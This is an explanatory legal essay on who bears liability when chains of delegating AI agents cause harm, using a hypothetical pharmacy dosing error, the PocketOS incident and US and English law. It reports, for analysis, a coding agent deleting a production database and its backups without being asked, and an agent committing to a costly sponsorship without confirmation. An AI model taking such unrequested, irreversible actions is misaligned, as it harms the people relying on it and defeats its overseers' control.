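# Who answers for harm passed along chains of delegating AI agents

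## How does harm pass along a chain of AI agents?

Liability for AI agents is the part of civil law that determines who pays when software acting on someone's behalf causes a loss. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take several steps toward a goal someone has given it. Agents now hand parts of their tasks to other agents, which may come from other firms and run on other models. Harm can then arise from how two agents interact, even if neither plainly failed. Someone still has to bear the loss, and the candidates may be firms that don't know of each other.

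AI agents cannot pay damages themselves. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, no jurisdiction treats an AI agent as a legal person, and the law attributes its actions to its owner. The article relies on the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that because AI agents lack intentions, responsibility goes to the humans or companies in the position of principal, the party for whom a legal agent acts. This tells a victim whom to sue when one firm uses one agent, but leaves several possible defendants in a chain. According to the law firm Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law Series overview*, courts have only begun to work on these problems, and they are applying negligence, product liability and agency law, which were not designed for such cases. US rules also vary by state, so Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability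 issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, start from the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of what US courts generally hold.

### How one agent hands work to another

A chain begins when a person or firm gives a task to an agent that splits it up and hands out the parts. That agent is the orchestrator, and an agent that does one of the parts is an AI sub-agent. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe how the orchestrator first breaks the task down and works out which parts can run side by side and which have to wait for others. They recommend that it keep splitting until each part is small enough for someone to check the result, for instance with an automated test. They criticize existing systems for relying mostly on rules of thumb.

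Next the orchestrator matches each part to an agent or tool that can do it. The firm that built the orchestrator may have fixed the match in advance, or it may have left the orchestrator to choose during the task with no person involved in the choice, which is called run-time selection. *Intelligent AI Delegation* even proposes open markets in which agents bid for work. An orchestrator can also create its own helpers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes sub-agents that an agent creates for one job, which often disappear when the job is over, from existing agents that merely receive part of the task. According to the same paper, an agent can currently create further agents with no registration and no record of the legal authority under which each one acts.

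Next, one agent hands off instructions or results to another. The orchestrator writes instructions and attaches the data it selects as relevant. The sub-agent may do the work itself or delegate it again, since, as Tomašev and colleagues note, an agent's assigned job can be to find other agents to do the work. When a result comes back up the chain, the orchestrator may check it or use it unchecked in the next step, such as placing an order, writing a record or sending an instruction to a machine. If a sub-agent is slow or its work fails a check, the orchestrator can replace it partway through, so the firms involved can change during the task.

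Errors pass along a chain because agents mostly do as they are told. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without question. They think this range covers nearly everything that does not trip a safety filter in current AI systems. If A delegates to B and B to C, a slight misunderstanding at A can reach C uncorrected, with each agent on the way "acting as an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". The damage depends a good deal on whether the last step is reversible. A bad email draft hurts nobody, but an executed trade or a deleted database can be hard to undo. In a shipping example from *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between agents, a carrier's agent reserves a port slot at fees above the limit set for the orchestrator, and the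 commitment is effectively irreversible once the carrier holds the slot. Such chains can be several agents long, which makes it hard to trace who was at fault for a failure.

Two open standards let agents from different firms connect without custom engineering. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) governs how AI models communicate with external systems, according to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?*. An agent can use it to reach a database or a calendar, for example. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, covers how one agent delegates work to another. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), an agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills and how to reach it, and an orchestrator reads the skills to decide where to send work. The two agents then exchange messages about the task until it ends in a state such as "completed" or "failed", and the finished product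 comes back as an "artifact". By design, the orchestrator does not see the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan. The aim is to let "independent, potentially opaque" systems communicate, possibly across vendors, according to an early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*. Ghumare counts more than 150 organisations that support A2A.

A2A standardises the form of the exchange. A message can contain structured data or plain text, and it is up to the two agents to interpret any numbers in the text.

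### The firms behind one task

Each agent has a short supply chain behind it. The model developer trains the AI model. The system provider combines a model, instructions and tools into an agent and offers it to others; Gabison and Xian observe that most system providers get their models from outside. A tool provider runs a service that the agent uses, such as a payment system or a cloud host. The deployer is the firm that uses the agent in its own business, and the user is the person who gives it the task. The outsider who is harmed may have dealt only with the deployer, or with nobody in the chain.

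One firm can fill several of these roles, and each additional agent can bring in another developer and another system provider. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes similar roles for a single agent. In its example, a business builds an agent on an open-source model that runs in someone else's cloud, the agent harms another company, and it is unclear who should pay.

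### A pharmacy and a missing unit

Suppose a pharmacy handles repeat prescriptions with an orchestrator that it bought from one firm and that runs on one developer's model. An order comes in for a liquid medicine, and the orchestrator needs to know the dose. At run time, it picks a dosing agent that a second firm offers and that runs on a second developer's model. The dosing agent works out the right dose and returns "5".

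The intended dose is 5 milligrams, but the orchestrator writes 5 millilitres on the dispensing instruction. The solution holds 10 mg of the drug per millilitre, so the correct volume is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 ml. The patient instead gets 5 × 10 = 50 mg, ten times the intended dose. The patient's loss is $1,000,000.

Each agent met its own specification. The dosing agent was required to give a number in milligrams, and its number was correct. The orchestrator was required to give quantities of liquid medicines in millilitres, and it did. No employee of any firm involved decided that this orchestrator should work with this dosing agent. A pharmacist would probably have noticed a tenfold overdose, but the pharmacy had switched off the pharmacist's check on repeat orders.

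Writing "mg" after the number might have prevented the injury, as might a rule in the orchestrator against using a number without a unit. The case is awkward for the law because several firms could each have easily prevented the harm, and each can point to another that could have done the same.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live database its customers relied on, along with the backups. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. (Cursor is now called Grok Build, according to Bonifacic (2026), *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.) It had been doing a routine job in a test environment when it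 ran into a problem with credentials. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it sent a deletion request to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Only one AI agent took part, so there was no handoff between agents, but the firms' roles are divided much as they are in the pharmacy.

| Role | Pharmacy case | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Two, one behind each agent | Anthropic |
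| System provider | The orchestrator's seller; the dosing agent's provider | Anysphere (Cursor) |
| Tool provider | None that matters | Railway |
| Deployer | The pharmacy | PocketOS |
| Injured outsider | The patient | Rental businesses and their customers |

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed two suppliers, Cursor and Railway. Crane complained that Cursor advertised safeguards that did not hold, and that Railway ran a destructive command without asking for confirmation and kept the backups in the same place as the data. Crane left the question of Anthropic's responsibility to a later post. Much of the publicity went to the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken after Crane asked for an explanation. The confession is weak evidence of what went wrong because, as Live Science points out,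 AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation.

Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explaining that the request had valid authentication, so Railway's system ran it as it would have run the same command from an ordinary script. Railway also reported that it had recovered the data, and it changed its system so that customers can reverse such deletions for 48 hours, as they already could on its dashboard. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* treats Railway's explanation as an apparent admission of some blame. When Live Science published its story, Anthropic had not yet answered its request for comment.

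Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service* for Cursor, a customer who turns on automatic code execution assumes all the risks, explicitly including data loss. The service comes "as is". Anysphere's total liability to a customer is capped at the greater of $100 or the fees from the previous six months, and excludes lost profits. These are the standard terms, but companies can have a separate agreement. Crane did not mention which terms applied to PocketOS or whether automatic execution was on.

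The rental businesses and their customers, at the end of the chain, bore the immediate loss. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the businesses had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Crane wrote that the failure "cascaded down to people who had no idea any of it was possible". Railway's recovery of the data prevented what would have been the largest loss, but it did not undo that weekend's losses, and Abdelwahab's post doesn't mention compensation. By then Crane had contacted lawyers.

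### Four legal ideas

To win a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a sensible firm would have, and thereby caused the harm. Gabison and Xian identify negligent selection and negligent supervision as the two forms that matter for anyone who delegates work. In their view, a firm's original choice of an AI agent can support a claim for negligent selection, while that agent's own choices of other agents fit better under negligent supervision. In the pharmacy case, the obvious target for a claim is the decision to switch off the pharmacist's check. The system providers are harder to hold liable because their agents worked as specified, so the patient would have to show that a careful firm would have written a different specification. That is difficult while standards of good practice are still forming, as Axios also notes.

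Under strict product liability, a firm that sells a defective product pays for the harm the defect causes, however careful it was, and the victim can claim against any link in the supply chain. The defect can be in how the particular item was made, in its design or in its warnings. Gabison and Xian explain that strict liability for design defects differs less from negligence than it sounds, since courts often ask whether a better design was available. The patient would argue that a dosing agent that returns a number without a unit is badly designed. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's note, similarly suggests that claimants may attack an agent for having too few guardrails or for acting in high-stakes matters without human approval. It is unsettled whether an AI agent is a product. Software has features of both a product and a service, and harm from services usually falls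 under negligence. Several scholars want strict liability for AI failures anyway, arguing that users cannot see inside these systems and providers can prevent accidents more cheaply. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to go that way under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful.

Vicarious liability makes one person or firm answer for the wrong of another, without any fault of its own. Typically the one who answers is an employer. If a delivery driver carelessly runs someone over while on a delivery, the victim can collect from the driver's employer. A firm is not normally liable in this way for an independent contractor, and courts tell employees from contractors by looking at the contract and at how much control the hiring firm exercised. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by somebody, and an AI agent cannot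 commit one in the ordinary sense because software is not a legal person. Unless courts treat the dosing agent's output as though a human assistant had produced it, the patient has to show a wrong by the firm behind it.

With few exceptions, a contract binds only the parties who made it. Two firms can agree in advance which of them bears a loss, cap the amount, or promise to reimburse each other. If Cursor's standard terms applied to PocketOS, they restrict what PocketOS can recover from Anysphere. The rental businesses never signed those terms, so the terms cannot by themselves reduce any claim the businesses may have in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. The patient is likewise not a party to whatever the pharmacy agreed with the orchestrator's seller. The pharmacy and the dosing agent's provider may have no negotiated agreement, since the orchestrator found the dosing agent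 by itself. Gabison and Xian, following the economist Ronald Coase, would leave much of the division of risk to contracts between providers and users, but they add that legislators and courts must first make clear who is liable when there is no contract.

### Three ways to describe what the orchestrator did

Lawyers could describe the pharmacy's accident in three established ways, and the choice affects who pays. The first is agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others and has rules for an agent who brings in a helper, known as a legal subagent. If those rules fit, the question is whether the orchestrator, by picking the dosing agent, appointed a subagent whose mistakes the pharmacy must answer for.

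The rules on contracted-out work cover a firm that hires an independent business to do a job. Under those rules, the question here is whether the pharmacy passed on responsibility for getting the dose right when it let an outside firm's software calculate it, or whether the pharmacy keeps that duty no matter who does the calculation.

In product liability, the component-parts doctrine protects the supplier of a sound part that someone else builds into a dangerous whole. Was the dosing agent such a part? If so, who built the whole, given that no person put the two agents together?

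## Does a firm answer for a sub-agent its AI agent appointed?

Under settled US agency law, an agent who brings in a helper answers to the principal for what the helper does. The rule assumes that everyone in the chain is a person or a firm. This isn't so when an AI agent picks an AI sub-agent, and lawyers have to choose between treating the software as a tool and focusing on the firms that run it.

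### The rule for people

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), agency exists when one person (the principal) shows that another (the agent) is to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. Section 3.15 covers the legal subagent, a person whom an agent appoints to do work the agent agreed to do for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the legal subagent's conduct.

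Suppose Ana owns a block of flats and hires Ben's letting firm to manage it. Ben's firm appoints Carla, who runs her own small business, to collect the rent, and Carla carelessly loses $20,000 of it. Ben's firm owes Ana the $20,000 even if Carla came with excellent references, and it can try to recover the money from Carla. Ben's firm picked Carla, instructs her and can drop her, while Ana may never have heard of her. If the firm could pass on its responsibility along with the work, Ana would lose what she had bargained for whenever it delegated.

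The result changes if Ana hires Carla herself, or tells Ben's firm to hire Carla on her behalf. Carla and Ben's firm are then co-agents who both work for Ana, and Ben's firm pays only if it was careless itself, for instance by ignoring signs that money was going missing. Whether a helper is a legal subagent or a co-agent depends on what the principal and the agent agreed, in words or by conduct, about who was to provide the service.

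An agent also needs authority to appoint a legal subagent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes two situations, drawn from the official comments to the Restatement, in which an agent can have that authority. The agent may reasonably believe, from something the principal said or did, that the principal consents, or it may be unable to reach the principal in an emergency and have to act to protect the principal's interests.

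All of this concerns what the members of the chain owe each other. Tenants and passers-by need a separate legal basis for holding Ana liable, and section 7.03 lists five.

| Section | When the principal is liable to an outsider | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7.04 | The agent had actual authority for the act, or the principal approved it afterwards, and the act was a tort or would have been one if the principal had done it | Ana tells Ben's firm to lock out a tenant who has a right to stay |
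| 7.05 | The principal was careless in choosing, training, supervising or controlling the agent | Ana hires Ben's firm although she knows it harasses tenants |
| 7.06 | The principal had a duty to protect the outsider and left its performance to someone else | The law obliges Ana to keep the stairs safe, and Ben's firm neglects them |
| 7.07 | The agent is an employee and commits a tort within the scope of employment | Ana's caretaker floods a flat while mending a pipe |
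| 7.08 | The agent commits a tort in dealings where it appears to have the principal's authority | Ben pockets a deposit from a newcomer whom Ana had sent to him |

Section 7.07 covers an employer's vicarious liability, also called respondeat superior. Ana probably would not have to pay under it if Carla knocked down a cyclist while driving to collect the rent, because Ana doesn't control how Carla drives.

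### Why an AI sub-agent is not a legal subagent

Only a person can be an agent in this sense. Section 1.04 defines a person as an individual, an organisation, a government or any other entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. Software is none of these. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. Comment e to section 1.04 likewise treats a program, at present, as an instrument of the person who uses it.

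So in the pharmacy case, the orchestrator is not the pharmacy's agent and has no authority of its own to pass on, and the dosing agent is not legally a subagent. Gabison and Xian reach a similar result from the definition of agency, which requires both sides to consent. In their view, current AI agents cannot give real consent.

### The AI agent as a tool

One option is to apply comment e literally and treat every AI agent as a tool of the firm that uses it. If the tool malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other instrument. This makes it easy to say who acted. The pharmacy cannot tell the patient that the orchestrator wrote "5 ml", just as it could not blame a printer.

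Deciding who was careless is harder. If a human technician had misread "5" as millilitres, the pharmacy would be liable under section 7.07 however carefully it ran its business, because the technician was negligent and was its employee. When the pharmacy replaces the technician with software, the patient can't rely on that rule and has to show that the pharmacy itself was negligent.

A court could look for that shortcoming in the output or in the decision to rely on the tool. If it judged the output, it would find that a careful pharmacy would not have written an instruction for ten times the right dose. If it judged the decision to rely on the tool, it would ask something like whether a driver whose brakes failed had maintained the car. On these facts, the pharmacy probably loses on either test because it switched off the pharmacist's check. If it had kept the check and a reasonably careful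 pharmacist had missed the error, it would owe the patient $1,000,000 under the first test and nothing under the second. Comment e, with its comparison to other instruments, fits the second test better.

Ayres and Balkin come close to the first. As Kolt summarises their argument, the law can hold the people behind an AI agent to objective standards and ascribe intentions to software that has none, and nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. The pharmacy would then have to meet the standard that applied when a technician did the job. This seems to me the right comparison from the patient's side, since the patient's risk did not change when the technician left. But Ayres and Balkin are arguing for a change in how courts apply the Restatement, not interpreting it.

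Gabison and Xian assume that the principal has enough control over its AI agents for vicarious liability to apply, but they don't explain whose wrong the principal would be answering for. They also offer the patient an alternative to vicarious liability. If a system is so complex or opaque that nobody can reconstruct what went wrong, a court may decide that the harm "speaks for itself" and infer carelessness from it. This brings negligence close to strict liability.

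Kolt borrows selectively from agency law rather than applying it directly to AI agents. A rule modelled on section 7.05 would apply to the firms that design, deploy and supervise an agent, but Kolt doubts that the usual limit to foreseeable harm suits software whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Kolt also quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could escape liability by controlling their AI less, because a principal's liability depends on its control over the agent. On that logic, switching off the pharmacist's check would count in the pharmacy's favour. Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to pay for it. That test is sensible, but it does not identify a single payer here, because the pharmacy and both system providers could each have prevented the overdose at little expense.

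The tool view also leaves open whose tool the dosing agent is. The pharmacy's software used it, but the provider runs it under its own instructions and sells it as a service. If it is the pharmacy's tool, the pharmacy did the whole job itself, using the provider's equipment. If it is the provider's tool, the provider itself answered a question about a dose and left out the unit.

### The English position

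On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on the same problem (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The taskforce is a group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos that clarifies how English law applies to new technology. Its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It does not bind courts, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

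According to Mishcon de Reya's summary, the taskforce rules out vicarious liability for an AI because an AI is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI negligently. In the pharmacy, if the manager was careless in switching off the check, the pharmacy answers for the manager, and nobody needs to decide the orchestrator's legal status.

The final statement also covers duties that a party cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. A party with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm that an AI causes in breach of it, even if it was reasonable to use the AI. This would close the gap that the tool view leaves, but only for those who owe such a duty. Whether a pharmacy owes one when it fills a repeat order depends on the law on contracted-out work.

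The taskforce also takes the view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does when it operates that way, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. But developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, so the two model developers in the pharmacy case would probably face little risk of liability.

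### The firms as agents and legal subagents

The alternative to treating the AI agents as tools is to apply agency law to the firms behind them. The pharmacy is then the principal, the orchestrator's seller is its agent, and the dosing agent's provider is the seller's legal subagent. Section 1.04 is no obstacle because all three are firms. The harder question is whether the seller and the provider each agreed to act on another firm's behalf and under its control.

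A seller that licenses the orchestrator and leaves the pharmacy to run it has only sold software. A seller that runs the orchestrator itself, and has promised to process the pharmacy's repeat orders as instructed, looks much more like an agent. The dosing provider looks least like one, because it answers every caller in the same way and takes no instructions about how to calculate. The comments to the Restatement, which Kolt quotes, acknowledge that it is often unclear whether someone is an agent, a legal subagent or merely a provider of services.

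A firm can appoint someone through software, just as it can place an order through software. The seller's firm did so here, although nobody there chose the dosing provider or perhaps even knew its name. The dosing provider advertised its skill to any orchestrator that asked, and the seller set its orchestrator to send work to agents that advertised such skills. Both firms had therefore agreed in advance, in general terms, to deal with firms like the other. If that were not enough to count as an appointment, a firm could shed responsibility for its helpers by automating the choice. Gabison and Xian also think that liability should not depend on whether a designer fixed the agents' roles in advance or left them to adapt.

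The better answer is therefore that the firm that runs the orchestrator on its own account made the appointment. If the seller runs it as a service, the seller appointed the dosing provider. If the pharmacy runs it, the pharmacy made the appointment. The dosing provider is then at most the seller's co-agent, and the seller does not answer for a co-agent's conduct. So which firm bears the loss can depend on who runs the orchestrator, even when the software and its choice are the same.

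The agent's authority to appoint a sub-agent is less of a problem. A pharmacy that accepts a service knowing it uses outside agents has shown that it consents to their appointment. If the pharmacy's settings allowed only approved agents, the seller would exceed its authority by using others. The emergency exception should rarely apply, because an orchestrator can usually stop and ask the pharmacy.

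Suppose the seller did appoint the dosing provider, and a court finds the provider careless for leaving out the unit. The pharmacy pays the patient $1,000,000 and can claim that amount from the seller, which can claim it from the dosing provider. The dosing provider would also owe duties directly to the pharmacy, since section 3.15 makes a legal subagent the agent of both the seller and the pharmacy. That matters because, as Gabison and Xian point out, nobody has a reason to improve the AI sub-agents if liability stops at the orchestrator.

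Contracts can remove much of this liability. If the seller's terms capped its liability at six months' fees, or $6,000, the pharmacy would recover $6,000 from the seller and would have to seek the other $994,000 from the dosing provider. And if the court finds that the dosing provider did nothing wrong, because it returned the correct number in the agreed form, the seller would answer only for its own part in the accident, which was that its orchestrator put "ml" after a number without a unit.

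### Mobley v. Workday

One US court has allowed a claim to proceed on the theory that a software vendor is its customers' agent. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its AI recommendations discriminated by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs, all over forty, joined. They allege that they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*.

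Workday objected that it was not the applicants' employer. But the federal discrimination statutes count an employer's agent as an employer, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains. In July 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case, finding it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates. The ruling relied heavily on how much of the hiring decision the software automated, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. Oliver worried that greater autonomy would let the operator escape liability, but here it helped keep the vendor in the case.

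The court considered only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. Nobody has yet proved that Workday was an agent or that its software discriminated. The court was also applying a statute that extends an employer's duties to its agents, but the patient in the pharmacy case would sue in negligence, where no such provision applies. The court's method still carries over. It treated the firm as the agent and asked which of the customer's functions the firm had taken over. On that approach, a seller that runs the pharmacy's repeat orders is a plausible agent, while a dosing provider that answers a single question is a doubtful one.

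The court is still deciding who may sue together. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally let applicants over forty bring their age claims as a group. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the plaintiffs' new claims. Workday says the allegations are false and its tools do not make hiring decisions.

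On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the wider class action, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argued that two companies had built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. Any firm in a chain of AI agents could make a similar argument. The class-action hearing is set for March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

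### Acts that nobody authorised

A firm may object that it never authorised the act that caused the harm. PocketOS had not asked its coding agent to delete anything, and the pharmacy never told the orchestrator to guess the units.

For human employees the objection is weaker than it sounds. Under section 7.07, an employee leaves the scope of employment only by pursuing an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer, so a driver who speeds against orders while making deliveries is still within it. Software fits the exception even less well. Kolt cites older writing in which a computer would never go off on "a frolic of its own", but cautions that it predates today's agents, which have shown limited but growing evidence of self-interested behaviour. The PocketOS agent, however, was trying to get past a credentials problem in the job it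 had been given.

A common reply to the objection is that granting broad access is itself the authorisation. This is often right where outsiders are concerned. A principal is bound when something it did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority, and valid credentials are good grounds for that belief. Railway's system ran the deletion because the request carried valid credentials.

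The reply is too strong as applied to the principal and the agent. Kolt quotes the law professor Tamar Frankel, who observed that people can use delegated power for more purposes than they are permitted to. A cleaner with the keys to an office has no authority to sell the furniture. Access is some evidence of what the principal wanted, but so are the instructions and the nature of the job.

With software, though, the firm gains little by winning this point. The limits on authority protect a principal from answering for another person's independent decision, and if the AI agent is a tool, there is no other person. A California statute also bars the defence that the AI acted on its own. Broad access then matters as evidence of the firm's own carelessness. The pharmacy let its orchestrator use any dosing agent it could find and act on the answer with nobody checking. A firm that had restricted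 the choice to agents it had tested, and had a pharmacist check their answers, would have a much better defence and would not need to argue about authority.

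## Does a firm answer for work it has contracted out?

A firm that hires an independent business is not normally liable for that business's carelessness. Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, calls this the rule that US cases and textbooks have long recited. The rule matters more as firms rely more on call centres, brokers, delivery services and other outside providers.

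The main reason for the rule is control. An independent contractor promises a result and decides how to produce it, and the Ohio Court of Appeals (2003) uses that test to tell contractors from employees. A hirer who cannot direct the work has little ability to make it safer. A second reason, given by the California Supreme Court in *Sandoval v. Qualcomm Incorporated* (2021), is that people usually hire contractors because contractors can do the job better and more safely than they could.

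A firm is generally not liable for a contractor's carelessness, but judges have made so many exceptions that a Minnesota court in 1937 thought the rule useful mainly "as a preamble to the catalog of its exceptions". The Restatements of Torts set out these exceptions. Under some, the hirer is liable for its own carelessness, for instance in choosing a bad contractor. Under others, a blameless hirer is liable for the contractor's carelessness, because the work is especially dangerous or the law does not let the hirer pass on the duty.

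### Is the dosing agent a contractor's service?

The dosing agent is software, so it cannot be a contractor, but the firm that offers it can. Contracting fits that firm better than agency does, since contractors normally choose their own methods. The lack of a negotiated agreement is not a major obstacle, because the California court counts work as contracted even if the agreement was informal.

Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues instead that today's AI agents resemble ordinary products. On that view, the pharmacy used a product rather than hiring anyone, and it answers for using that product carelessly, much as a doctor would who knew a tool's error rate and relied on it anyway. The two views lead to similar results for the pharmacy because both depend on how carefully it chose and used the dosing agent. The choice between them matters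 more to the provider, which might face strict liability for a defective product under the product view.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) instead compares the AI agent itself to a contractor. In one example, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos and woke to find it had agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. He set the goal and the agent picked the means, so Yao would look first to the developer or deployer that let the agent make such commitments without confirmation. This reasoning would not help the pharmacy, a deployer that removed a confirmation step.

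Before considering any exception, a court has to decide what the pharmacy contracted out. The mistake occurred when the orchestrator read "5" as millilitres. If the pharmacy runs the orchestrator, the mistake happened in its own work and the contractor rule does not protect it. If the seller runs the orchestrator as a service, the mistake happened in contracted-out work, and the patient needs an exception to hold the pharmacy liable for it. In both cases, switching off the pharmacist's check was the pharmacy's own act.

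### Careless selection and careless instructions

Section 411 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts makes a hirer liable for physical harm to outsiders if it failed to take reasonable care to find a competent and careful contractor. Most states have adopted this rule, and the Minnesota Supreme Court did so in *Alonzo v. Menholt* (2024). Menholt Farms had hired a neighbour, Braaten Farms, to haul sugar beets. Braaten's driver, who had a suspended licence and several convictions for driving while impaired, crossed the centre line and badly injured another trucker. Braaten had checked the driver only by asking about his licence and seeing it from a foot away. Menholt Farms never asked how Braaten screened its drivers.

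How thoroughly a hirer must check a contractor depends on how dangerous the work is and how much skill it takes. For simple, low-risk work, the hirer may assume that a contractor with a good reputation is competent, while for highly dangerous work that takes special skill, it may have to investigate at length. Section 411 also applies only if the harm comes from the same shortcoming that made the choice of contractor careless, so it does not cover an accident that an unskilled contractor causes through plain inattention. In *Alonzo*, the justices split evenly on whether Menholt Farms had been careless enough to face a trial, so the lower court's ruling in its favour stood.

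Freight brokers are a closer match for an orchestrator, because their business is picking other firms to do the work. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *No Longer a Free Ride* (2026), the broker C.H. Robinson gave a load to a trucking company with a "conditional" federal safety rating and recorded problems in driver qualifications and crash rates. One of the company's trucks hit Shawn Montgomery, who lost a leg. In May 2026 the US Supreme Court held unanimously that federal trucking law does not block people injured in this way from suing the broker for negligent hiring, but it did not decide whether C.H. Robinson had been negligent. Justice Kavanaugh added that brokers who vet carriers reasonably and use reputable ones should be able to defend themselves, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds Negligent-Hiring Claims Against Freight Brokers Survive FAAAA Preemption*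 (2026). He also expected some of the added litigation and insurance costs to reach consumers, according to AJC's *Supreme Court says man who lost leg can sue major logistics company* (2026).

If the seller runs the orchestrator, its role is roughly that of C.H. Robinson, the broker, and the dosing provider's is that of the trucking company. The pharmacy is then the shipper, and the Court did not address whether a shipper is liable for its choice of broker.

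A hirer can also choose a contractor well and then give it bad instructions. *Sandoval* cites an earlier case in which Wal-Mart asked a contractor to use equipment that turned out to be faulty, and was liable when one of the contractor's workers got hurt. The pharmacy case would look similar if the orchestrator had told the dosing agent to return only a number, because the hirer's own instruction would then have excluded the unit.

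### What would careful selection look like?

Working out a drug dose takes skill and is dangerous if done badly, so the firm's duty to check who does it is near its strictest. The orchestrator chose the dosing agent, but a person set the selection criteria, and a court would examine them. A directory entry is the provider's own description of its service, so relying on it alone is not much better than seeing a licence from a foot away.

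Test results are more useful if they come from someone other than the provider and cover both the version now in use and the kind of order being placed. Good results for tablets are weak evidence about liquids. The orchestrator, or the firm that runs it, can also send trial orders whose correct answers it already knows. Short trials find consistent faults but mostly miss rare ones. If an agent gets 1 order in 100 wrong at random, 20 trial calls have about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of missing the fault, and it takes about 300 calls to bring that down to 5%.

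The dosing agent consistently left out the unit, so one test call would have revealed the fault if the test had run through to the dispensing instruction, where 5 mg became 5 ml. A test that only compared the agent's numbers with the correct doses in milligrams would have passed it every time. A simpler safeguard is to refuse any agent that does not declare its units in a fixed field of its answer.

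Hanson Bridgett advises freight brokers to have a standard selection process, records made at the time, periodic review and a procedure for doubtful carriers. This advice also suits firms that delegate to AI agents. For the pharmacy, it would mean a list of tested agents, a log of which version the orchestrator used and why, new tests after each update, and a rule that the orchestrator stops and asks a person if no agent on the list is available. Most of this work happens once, before any order arrives, so the need for speed at run time is a weak reason to skip it.

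The patient would still have to get past the causation limit. The provider can argue that its agent was competent, so incompetence didn't cause the harm. The patient's better argument is that the agent was a careless choice because it returned numbers without units, and that this led directly to the overdose. That argument seems sound, but the patient would have to convince a court that careful firms insist on units.

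A professional who relies on a specialist, such as a physician who follows a radiologist's reading, has a related duty. Yao describes it as a duty to question advice that is obviously wrong or ambiguous. The duty weakens if the specialist hides information the professional needs to judge the advice. A "5" with no unit is obviously ambiguous, so the pharmacy, or whoever ran the orchestrator for it, had reason to ask.

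### Retained control

A hirer that keeps control over part of the contractor's work owes others reasonable care in how it uses that control (section 414 of the Second Restatement, section 56 of the Third). Under *Sandoval*, a hirer keeps control only if its authority limits the contractor's freedom to do the work in its own way. Rights to inspect the work, stop it, make suggestions or prescribe alterations are not enough. In one case the court cites, a hirer met the test by forbidding its contractor to put up a road barricade that might have prevented an injury.

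The rule assumes that a firm doesn't control how its contractor works, and that assumption is less reliable for AI agents. A firm that hires an electrician can't usefully dictate each movement, and the electrician can refuse a dangerous order. An orchestrator can rewrite an AI sub-agent's instructions before every step, and the sub-agent will rarely refuse. The size of the difference depends on the sub-agent.

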